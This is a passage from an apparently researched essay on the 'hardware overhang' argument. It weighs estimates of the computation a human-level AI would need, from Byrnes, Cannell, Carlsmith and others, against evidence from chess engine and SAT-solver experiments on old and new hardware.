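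### Finding the small form

Even if a network has a form that takes less computation to run, we may not be able to find it. For very small circuits, people can find the best one by trying every possibility. Donald Knuth worked out the smallest circuit for each of the roughly 4.3 billion functions of five bits and found that none needs more than 12 gates. There are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions of six bits. Just checking that two circuits with 784 inputs always give the same output could take 2⁷⁸⁴ tests in the worst case, and computer scientists believe that no method is fast for all circuits.

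Encryption shows how a network could have a short equivalent that nobody can find. Imagine an enormous network that encrypts messages perfectly with one secret 128-bit key. A program of a few kilobytes could do the same job if it contained the key. But as far as anyone knows, finding the key from the network's answers alone takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. Inspecting the network's weights might reveal the key, or might not if it is spread over billions of them. If it can't be found, step 3 is true and step 4 is false.

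However, the hardness results concern the worst case and exact equivalence, and the overhang argument doesn't quite depend on either. Chip designers routinely shrink circuits with software that replaces small pieces with simpler ones, without knowing the best possible circuit. An AI that makes a few more mistakes than the original would also be good enough for many purposes. The theory rules out a method that always succeeds, but a large improvement could still come from luck or insight.

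### Does recognising a cat have a short form?

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares predicts that anyone who understood in detail how a language model works would find an "incredible mess" of hacks and coincidences. He argues that such a mess is presumably inefficient and prone to error, so the reasoning that untangles it will also make the AI more capable. He allows a small chance that the system is elegant inside, and makes an exception for an AI that has already been improving its own design. Soares is writing about safety research, which he fears will speed up AI before it makes AI safe, but his argument also supports step 4 if "more capable" includes doing the same work with less computation.

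Soares also suggests a test of real understanding, in which people write by hand small programs that do parts of what a trained AI does and that nobody knew how to write before. MIPS and the dark matter formula come closest to passing, and in both cases the simpler version was better than the network in some way, as he would predict. For large models, the simpler version has so far been worse. When OpenAI (2024) passed GPT-4's internal numbers through a second network that sorted them into 16 million features, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with about a tenth of the computation, because the features left out much of what the model had learned. Soares could fairly answer that this is a sign of poor understanding, since his claim is about what people will find once they understand the whole model.

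In an online debate about efficiency, one critic doubted that image recognition has a simple core. The critic argued that we recognise a cat because we know about whiskers, ears, fur, tails and the way animals move. Any system that does the job has to store such details somewhere, and compressing them away would mean losing them. The critic thought the same was true of many areas of intelligence, and was sceptical that any single insight would make AI much more efficient all at once.

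Gwern replied that people routinely distil image networks to a tenth or a hundredth of their size and run them on phones, which should be impossible if the critic were right. The critic answered that a distilled network is still a network, with the redundant weights removed. Gwern objected that this describes pruning, not distillation, and that the critic was explaining away every counterexample.

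They were partly arguing about different things. Distillation shows that the original network was larger than the skill required, which refutes the strongest version of the critic's claim. It doesn't show that recognition has a simple core, because the small network may hold the same details in less space. The logic circuits are a better test, since cats are one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10. At 4 bits per gate, the largest trained circuit takes up at most 30 MB, and less in practice because it uses the same trees of gates at every position. So 30 MB is enough to tell cats from nine other things with moderate accuracy. But going from 28.9 to 61 million gates raised accuracy only from 85.0 to 86.3 per cent, as one would expect if each further improvement needs many more details. Another participant had asked whether vision takes megabytes, gigabytes or terabytes of such rules of thumb,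 and that question remains open.

The same participant distinguished what a system has learned from how it learns. A short learning algorithm can produce a huge number of rules, so the critic could be right about cats even if intelligence has a compact core. Supporters of a compact core usually mean planning and search, which let an agent pursue a goal in an unfamiliar situation. One of them expected better general-purpose search methods to be found, and pointed out that new algorithms have often reduced the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. The critic agreed this was possible but saw no reason to expect it by default.

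The conversion experiments cover recognition, arithmetic, physics and single well-defined tasks, so none of them tests that claim. Nobody has yet isolated a general planner in a trained network, let alone rewritten one as a program. Even a short planner would need information about the things in the world it plans around, such as animals and contracts.

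## Does the human brain show that a home computer would be enough?

The human brain can plan, learn and do science on about 20 watts, so at least one form of general intelligence needs little energy. This makes the brain the best evidence for step 3 on the loose reading, where the cheaper system only has to match the network's competence, however it works. But estimates of the computer that an equally capable AI would need range from a 1982 processor to thousands of modern graphics cards.

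### The case for one gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes asks what hardware could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have used that time to make it more efficient. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, could run it at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

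The second target is much easier, since it allows for ten years of hardware improvements and a fivefold slowdown, yet Byrnes's probability for it is only ten percentage points higher. Most of his doubt must therefore come from the possibility that he is wrong by a very large factor.

His estimate starts with how the brain's cells communicate. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike affects the next neuron through a synapse, a junction whose strength changes with learning, much like a weight in a neural network.

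1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and a spike passes through each one between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses a second.
2. Imitating the effect of one spike at one synapse takes about 1 FLOP, so imitating all of them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³.
3. A program that carried out the brain's algorithm directly, without simulating neurons, might need only a hundredth of that.

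The first two steps adapt figures from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith allowed for up to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Byrnes thinks the 10¹⁵ figure comes from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that treated all neurons like the best-connected kind. He chose 1 FLOP per spike partly because of a model in which synapses compute little more than ANDs and ORs. A chip engineer in the comments objected that each synapse multiplies the incoming pulse by its own strength and adds the result to the neuron's voltage. Those two operations would still be only about 2 FLOP per spike.

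The third step matters more. Byrnes compares two ways a laptop can multiply numbers. It can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes far longer. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 MHz. Imitating it perfectly took a 3 GHz PC, a thousand times faster, although 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s had run the same games with a few visible errors.

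Settling for "good enough" therefore cut the required clock speed by a factor of 120, close to Byrnes's hundredfold. But the people who wrote those programs knew what the console's chips were for, and nobody knows that about most of the brain's circuits. Byrnes acknowledges that he offers no justification for the factor of a hundred.

### How much has a brain learned?

Byrnes estimates the brain's memory by comparing it with GPT-3. He guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 GB with little loss, and that it would still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about subjects such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects. One person's knowledge of these subjects would therefore take up 1 GB. He thinks it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB, or roughly 100 billion bits. As a check, someone who permanently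 stored 100 bits a second would take 25 years to reach that total, and Byrnes suspects even this rate is too high.

That comes to a thousand synapses for every bit, which seems like too many. Byrnes gives two possible reasons. First, each patch of the visual cortex has to learn its own edge detector, while an image-recognition network can use the same one everywhere in a picture. Second, synapses also do the brain's calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

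An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and reads about 1,000 GB a second, so it could hold 10 GB and go through all of it 100 times a second. People probably don't search their whole memory for every thought anyway. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing they saw at school until a friend mentions the drawing.

The weak point is the comparison with GPT-3. One commenter objected that it assumes a 2022 language model already holds everything human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question. Another reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Well-compressed text of that length takes up about 3 GB, and Peek also memorised telephone books, which compress badly. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB but kept the same probabilities.

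The corrected figure of a hundred gigabytes is four times the memory of an RTX 4090 graphics card. Two 64 GB modules of ordinary PC memory could hold that much, but the PC could read all of it only about once a second, at a combined 102 GB a second. The estimate would then depend on most memories staying idle at any moment, as the example of the painting suggests they do.

Byrnes also acknowledged that he had confused what a brain has learned with the space it needs for learning. He now pictures memory as a fairly small model of the world alongside a huge number of unlikely guesses, which the brain keeps in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why developers get better small networks by training a large one and distilling it, since the small network can leave out the guesses. However, Byrnes expects a real AGI to keep learning while it runs, so it would still need to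 store the guesses. He thinks they matter for less than 1 per cent of the brain's operations. If so, slower memory might be enough to hold them.

### Other estimates

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. Byrnes's estimate follows the first, which counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. The second starts with a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit, and the fourth uses the amount of communication between neurons. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 per cent.

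| Estimate | FLOP/s | Number of RTX 4090s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| Metaculus, median in January 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |

The last column is only a conversion of units. Carlsmith warns that his figures can't show which computers would be enough, because they assume ample memory and bandwidth. He also stresses how little neuroscientists understand about the brain. Scientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods still failed to show how the chip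 processes information.

The highest estimate comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. It asked how much computing power a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration, and the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s when Byrnes wrote. Byrnes thinks this is at least 3,000 times too high. He also notes that an AI could meet the Metaculus standard with much less ability than von Neumann had. A huge language model might do so by brute force, while an AI as good as von Neumann would need new ideas that also make it more efficient. If he is right, the weaker system could need more computing power than the stronger one, because the amount needed depends so much on the algorithm.

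At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if humans managed it on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim.

One objection is that a 286 was too slow to run an AI that watches detailed live video. Video at a modest 640 × 480 pixels and 25 frames a second contains 7.7 million pixels a second. A typical 286 ran at 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second and needed at least two for most instructions, so it couldn't do even a few operations on each pixel. But an AI that only reads and writes could still be very capable.

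Byrnes's own objection, which concerns memory, is harder to answer. A 286 can address only 16 MB, which someone who stored 100 bits a second would fill in about 15 days. He suspects that this is too little knowledge for so complicated a world, and the chip is probably too slow to work out missing facts whenever it needs them. A home computer from 1995 usually had no more than 16 MB of working memory, though it also had a hard disk of several hundred megabytes.

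Yudkowsky's claims raise the question of how far an AI could improve on the brain. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a brain much smaller than an insect's can beat people at chess if it is designed for chess. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, since a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks the human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but he doesn't know by how much. He finds it conceivable that a mind no cleverer than a crow could outdo people at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

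Byrnes is less hopeful about such savings. When people propose a better design for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already does the same thing or something better. Leaving out abilities such as smell might save a factor of two. He expects larger savings from the change of hardware, because the brain has to work around very slow signals. He thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists to do this.

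### A graphics card is not a brain

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, raised the most serious objection to the idea that a gaming PC would be enough. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, he accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses a second but denied that a graphics card could process them at its quoted speed.

A synapse does nothing until a spike arrives, but a graphics card reaches its quoted speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, in which every entry is used in every step. A dense table of the brain's connections would also need an entry for every pair of nearby neurons with no synapse between them. Cannell estimates that at least nine in ten entries would be zeros, so 10¹⁴ synapses would need a table of at least 10¹⁵ entries. Going through that table 100 times a second would take at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 1,200 times the card's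 quoted speed.

Even if the card skipped the zeros, the speed of reading from memory would limit it, as it does when a home computer runs a language model. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ operations a second, the card would have to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 reads 10¹², so Cannell concludes that the job would take about 100 cards.

Memory capacity is an even bigger problem. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that synapses store roughly 5 bits each. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would need 62.5 TB, the memory of about 2,600 RTX 4090s. He estimates that about 1,000 GPUs, presumably data-centre models with more memory, could hold a brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once.

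On these figures, there could be a hardware overhang in data centres but not on home computers. A data centre running many copies would need only one GPU per copy on average, but a single copy could not run on one GPU. This saving depends on the copies sharing one set of weights. If each copy kept learning from its own experience, as Byrnes expects an AGI to do, their weights would diverge and the copies could no longer share all of them.

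Byrnes's main reply is that an AI needs to store what the brain has learned, which he put at 10 GB, and not the state of every synapse. Cannell answers that the brain's bulky storage may reduce the arithmetic it has to do. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, for example, but it has to use all its parameters to work out what is at a single point. A larger data structure, such as a tree or a table, can find the same answer in a few steps. If the brain works like the larger structure, compressing its knowledge into 10 GB would greatly increase the arithmetic.

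Byrnes tests this idea by comparing the brain with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge much more compactly. Suppose a thought lasts 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex, and the whole cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The thought then requires 3 × 10¹² FLOP. Byrnes estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 requires 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much, so the brain's bulkier storage doesn't seem to reduce the arithmetic it has to do.

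His figure for GPT-3 is too low. At 6 FLOP for each of its 175 billion parameters, the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP. GPT-3 still comes out slightly ahead. Cannell put GPT-3 and the brain within the same range of uncertainty and argued that the brain's size helps in another way, because the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. Neither can show that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes as much as a human thought, so the comparison is weak evidence for either side.

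Byrnes also denies that a program would need one artificial neuron for each real one. If the brain represents an idea by firing a random set of neurons, a program could use a serial number instead. A column of 100 neurons might do a job that a GPU could do in a few clock cycles. This is possible, but a programmer would have to know what the neurons are doing before replacing them with simpler code.

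Cannell's objection is convincing against simulating a brain on a gaming PC, but much weaker against running a program that reaches the same competence in another way. Byrnes's hundredfold reduction would bring Cannell's hundred cards down to one, provided that it applied to memory traffic as well as arithmetic. The case for a single card therefore depends heavily on this reduction, the one factor that Byrnes doesn't try to justify.

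### How close is the brain to physical limits?

Cannell has a second argument against large and sudden savings, based on energy. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, which depends on the temperature. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell applies a similar minimum to every nanometre that a signal travels along a wire or nerve fibre. He calculates from the total length of the brain's fibres and their signalling rate that communication alone requires between 0.1 and 1 watt. He concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best that any machine of its size and layout could do. He estimates that current GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits.

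If so, an AI that matched the brain would already have used up most of the possible improvement in chips, leaving little room for a sudden advance. Cannell also calculates how much energy a GPU uses because its memory is separate from its processor. A network the size of the brain holds about 10¹⁵ bits, and moving them 3 centimetres from memory to the processor takes about 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this because it stores each connection's strength where it uses it.

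Byrnes had already encountered a related argument among the Metaculus forecasters. Anthony Aguirre thought that evolution had probably brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit, in which case its 20 watts would be enough for an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes replied that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a signal, without computing anything.

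He and Cannell could both be right. The brain may be near the limit of energy efficiency for a machine that sends so many signals so far, but still send many more signals than the task requires. Cannell treats the efficiency of the brain's layout as a separate question about circuits and algorithms. The hardware overhang argument is about how many operations a skill needs, which the minimum energy per operation doesn't determine.

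Other critics replied that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Byrnes calculated that a chip using 1,000 times as much energy as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be very cheap for work at von Neumann's level. But 20 kilowatts is at least five times what an ordinary household socket can supply, so Cannell's argument still counts against a home computer that simulates the brain inefficiently.

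Cannell developed the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, which considers the computation needed to train a brain rather than run one. He estimates that a brain does between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 30 years and moves about as many bytes in and out of memory. GPUs can do 100 to 1,000 times more arithmetic than memory operations, so a training run with as many FLOP as the brain moves far less data in and out of memory. He predicted that AGI would take about as much training computation as GPT-4. After a critic who posts as DaemonicSigil disputed his claims about efficiency, Cannell partly rewrote his argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

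### From a brain to a language model

Even if Byrnes is right that a gaming PC would be enough, his conclusion doesn't fully support the hardware overhang argument. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on modest hardware, but that doesn't mean anyone could achieve this by rewriting a trained language model. Evolution didn't produce the brain by shrinking something larger, and no step in Byrnes's estimate starts from a network's weights, except that he uses GPT-3 to guess how much a person knows.

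Byrnes expects an AI that needs so little computing power to be a different kind of system from a language model. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to use much the same learning method throughout. He adds that the human genome is too small to specify a very complicated design, yet that one design has enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. He admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars.

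In the 2025 essay, Byrnes goes further than the 2023 estimate and guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. Cannell's figures suggest that training on one GPU would take too long, since an RTX 4090 running at full speed would need 38 years to perform even 10²³ FLOP.

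If Byrnes is right about training, step 1 of the hardware overhang argument is wrong. The first human-level AI might never be an enormous network, so there would be no expensive system to convert into a cheap one. He had already argued in 2023 that a start-up or university group might find the new algorithm and develop it on whatever machines it had. There would still be an overhang in the oldest sense of the word, because millions of suitable computers would already exist when the software arrived.

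If language models reach human level first, contrary to what Byrnes expects, his estimate won't apply to them. He lists this kind of outcome as the most likely way for his estimate to fail badly. Researchers might miss an important principle that the brain uses, make up for it with scale, and still not have found it several years later. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes states his belief that language models will never scale to superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for it there.

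Language models could also help find the missing principle, and a more efficient AI could then replace them. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools but doubts they will make the discovery themselves. If they did, step 4 would be true on the loose reading without anyone having converted a network. How soon that might happen depends on how hard the principle is to find, which no one can work out from the number of synapses in a brain or the speed of a graphics card.

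## What do chess and other old problems show?

Nobody can test future AI software on today's home computers, but people can run recent software on old computers, or slow it down to match their speed, to see how much the old machines could have done with better programs. Chess is the usual test case because programmers have worked on it since the 1950s and a common scale measures how well programs play.

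### Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that ended on 11 May 1997. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) treats that date as the end of a long quest to build a computer of world-champion class. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that could only play chess.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player with a 100-point lead should therefore score 64 per cent, and one with a 400-point lead should score 91 per cent. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2850.

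In 2020 Michael Hippke asked how small a computer could have reached that level with better software. He used Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, and simulated older PCs by limiting the number of positions it could search. He ran about 10,000 games against slower versions of the program and against older programs with known ratings. He then converted each speed into MIPS (millions of instructions per second, a rough measure of processor speed) and looked up when processors of that speed went on sale.

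| Processor speed (MIPS) | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3407 |
| 8,738 | 3290 |
| 1,092 | 3181 |
| 273 | 3051 |
| 68 | 2831 |
| 17 | 2470 |
| 4.3 | 1910 |

Stockfish 8 dropped to Kasparov's level at about 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, which a home user could buy in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With the right program, a desktop PC could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer did. Hippke put the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude in computation, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, but that is the maximum. Compared with programs from around 2000, the reduction in computation was about 30-fold, and it was smaller still on the 386 PCs of the late 1980s.

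He also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a large neural network, and found that it handled slow hardware less well, especially without a graphics card. The gap was modest in the one comparison he gave, where Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium and Stockfish 8 would need about half as much computation to match it. But some old machines couldn't have run a large network at all, and Hippke concluded that if AGI depends on hardware that older computers lack, the overhang will be smaller until factories have made enough of the new hardware.

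### How firm is the date?

Hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB of memory throughout, mainly to store positions it had already analysed. A participant in the 2016 forum thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?* thought a 486 machine could hold no more than 32 MB. Hippke accepted that 1 GB was unrealistic but expected it to make a difference of less than a year. Hippke (2021), *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, puts the effect of memory size on Stockfish at only a few Elo points.

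MIPS ratings are a less reliable basis for estimating the date. On the benchmarks Hippke cited, a recent AMD processor searches about 47 positions per million instructions and a 150 MHz Pentium about 20. Using MIPS ratings to scale down from a recent processor therefore gives more than double an old processor's actual search speed.

To avoid this problem, he repeated the work with speeds measured by running Stockfish on real PCs. This moved the date at which Stockfish on a PC could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997 (Hippke 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*). The PC programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, which still leaves a gap of roughly ten years. The comparison programs come from the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in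 chess AI*).

Hippke's own measurements suggest that the new date, 1997, is too late. By interpolation in his results, Stockfish 8 needs to search about 83,000 positions per move to play at 2850. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 as searching 6,200 positions a second. That machine would search 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move that he used as his baseline, and more than a million in the three minutes usual in tournaments. However, Hippke allows for an error of a factor of a few in matching speeds to years.

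A rating of 2850 may also not mean quite the same thing on both lists, because Kasparov earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against programs. Near that level, halving the computation lowers Stockfish's rating by roughly 90 to 175 points, so an error of 100 points would change the estimate of the computing power needed by only about a factor of two.

Testing a program against other versions of itself also exaggerates differences in strength. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3, but the gap is 379 points on a rating list that includes many different programs. If the same thing happened in Hippke's matches between slowed-down versions of Stockfish, the slow versions were stronger than he thought.

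A hobbyist in the 2016 thread had already run a small independent check. He altered Stockfish to use 1/2400 of its allotted time, to imitate a 33 MHz 486. Its performance rating was 2722, plus or minus 90 points, over 40 games against an older program. That is well below Kasparov's rating, but the imitated machine had a third of the clock speed of Hippke's 486 and was playing fast games.

### Better programs, or programs for bigger computers?

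According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second. That is 36 billion in three minutes, while Stockfish 8 needs 83,000 to play about as well. Programs count positions differently, so the comparison of work is inexact, but a difference of more than 400,000-fold has to come mainly from choosing which positions to look at.

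A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so examining every line eight moves deep, four by each side, would mean 35⁸ or about 2 × 10¹² positions. Chess programs avoid most of this work by dropping a move once they find a strong reply to it, and by looking less deeply at moves that seem poor. Suppose an old program searches six moves at each step and a new one searches three. The new program does 16 times less work when searching four moves deep, and about 1,000 times less when searching ten moves deep.

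The saving therefore grows with the depth of the search, and a faster computer searches deeper. This would explain why Hippke's gap shrinks on very slow machines. It also makes it ambiguous to ask how much chess software has improved, as Paul Christiano pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers, and offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that separated the three.

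He wanted two matches. In one, the old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the new program's computation is cut until the two play equally well. In the other, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the old program's computation is raised until they play equally well. If the increase in the second match were a much larger factor than the cut in the first, much of the apparent progress would be adaptation to modern hardware. The first match matters more for the hardware overhang argument because step 5 is about machines that people already own.

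In 2020, Hippke had done something close to the first match. In response to Christiano, he found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much time to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over the same period, so software contributed more than hardware. In the other direction, Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 while searching 27 times fewer positions. The two factors are close, which suggests little adaptation over those eight years. But the second is based on ten games, and Stockfish 13 takes longer over each position.

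The result is different over a longer period. Hippke played 1,911 games on one modern processor between Stockfish 13 and Rebel 6, one of the best programs of the 1990s. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 rating points below Stockfish. To match Stockfish, Rebel had to search 800 times as many positions per move, 16 million against 20,000.

Rebel gained surprisingly little from modern hardware. Its rating rose by only 274 points, from 2415 to 2689, when it had about 200 times as much computation as on a 90 MHz Pentium. The 800-fold figure comes from a match at that modern speed, where a program written for small computers is at its greatest disadvantage, so the figure does not measure how much capacity 1990s programmers left unused on 1990s PCs.

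### A small network on an ordinary processor

The most relevant hand-written part of Stockfish 8 is its evaluation, a formula that scores each position once the search stops looking ahead. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network to do this scoring. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes it as an "efficiently updatable neural network", a design first used in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

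The first layer of the network adds up lists of weights, one for each piece on the board, and each list depends on the piece and its square. If a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the list for a knight on f3, without adding up the other pieces again. Since a search goes through millions of positions that differ by a move or two, this avoids most of the first layer's computation, and the network runs well on an ordinary processor.

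The weights are also small integers. A commenter in *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* said that converting them from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 16 and 8 bits was a "huge challenge". According to a participant in *Basic NNUE questions* (2021), rounding to 8 bits changes Stockfish's evaluation by at most about a tenth of a pawn in positions that aren't already lopsided.

In the developers' test of 60,000 fast games, the version of Stockfish with the network scored 63 per cent against the version with the hand-written formula, a lead of 93 Elo points. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that the new version searched only half as many positions a second. It still won because it evaluated each position more accurately.

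The developers trained the network on positions that Stockfish had scored by searching some way ahead, so that it learned to predict quickly what a search would find. For version 14, in 2021, the Stockfish team added billions of positions scored by Leela. A large network that runs best on graphics cards thus helped people make a small one that runs on a home PC, much as steps 3 and 4 of the overhang argument describe. But the small network doesn't evaluate positions as well as Leela's by itself. It plays so well because it works with a very fast search that programmers had spent decades improving.

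Progress on the same hardware has continued since. By its developers' own estimate, Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. This is a fall in running cost in the sense used here.

NNUE is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to turn networks into ordinary programs. Chess experts had refined the hand-written evaluation for years, but it was still about 250 points weaker than NNUE when the developers deleted it in August 2023. In this case, replacing an ordinary program with a network reduced the computation needed to reach a given standard of play. NNUE also doesn't allow even older PCs to reach Kasparov's level. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's question thought that it needed more memory than a 1997 machine had, and recommended the last version without it for such tests.

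Another participant described a larger jump in Go. KataGo, a program with a trained network, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search, a level older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. He gave most of the credit to modern hardware, which had made it practical to train the network. Christiano wanted to leave out knowledge that came from large computers, because he was trying to measure the results of human research. That knowledge is relevant to the overhang argument, though, since the large computers will already exist when people start looking for a form of AI that needs less computation.

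### Old and new solvers on one logic problem

Chess might be unusual, but other researchers have made a similar comparison using the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula built from yes-or-no variables and has to find values that make it true, or prove that there are none. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

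Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 PC | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
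| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old PC, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new computer. Two decades of software progress therefore helped slightly more than two decades of hardware progress. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solved it, both teams solved 124.

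This is also a version of Christiano's two-way experiment. Switching from the old solvers to the new ones raised the average from 53 to 94 on the 1999 PC and from 80 to 191 on the 2019 computer. MapleSat is the clearest case of adaptation. It won a 2019 competition and solved more problems than any other solver on the new computer, but it came last of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it heavily for modern machines.

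Some of the difference between old and new solvers might come from better programming rather than better methods. Donald Knuth's solvers help check this, because he wrote each generation of methods in the same plain style, without tricks for particular hardware. His simplest solver makes a guess, follows its consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. His most advanced one also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a rule against repeating them. The simple solver solved 6 problems on the 1999 PC and 4 on the 2019 computer, while the advanced one solved 31 and 98. The simple solver therefore did no better on the newer hardware by itself, though it solved 45 problems when another program simplified the formulas first.

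The result has two weaknesses. Fichte and colleagues counted solved problems rather than comparing running times, so nobody can convert their table into a hundredfold or thousandfold saving. The problems also came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had widely used them to tune solvers. This favours the new solvers, whose developers could have tuned them on the same problems.

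### From search to neural networks

Hippke expected future algorithms to make similar use of today's hardware, with savings of two to three orders of magnitude. One critic replied that his experiment shows only that an overhang existed when IBM built Deep Blue, not that one exists for chess now. The critic added that binary addition never had an overhang, because the first method a sensible person thinks of is close to the best. Hippke suspected that little further improvement was possible on a 486.

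Christiano faced a related objection, that people study chess because it is easy to measure. If a game has a long record of steady gains, then no single discovery solved it, whereas on other problems one paper has cut the computation by many orders of magnitude, or nobody has improved on the earliest methods. He replied that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about. He also thought that machine learning, like chess programming, advances by accumulating small tricks. That is a fair description of quantisation and pruning, but if it holds for AI in general, it is better evidence for a large fall in cost than for a quick one.

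In both chess and SAT, most of the reduction in computation came from searching a huge number of possibilities more cleverly, with small improvements multiplying at every step. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to write each token, with no tree of alternatives to prune, so it can't gain from better search in the same way. The comparison with chess and SAT may fit better for systems that write long chains of reasoning, since they use many of their tokens on approaches that lead nowhere.

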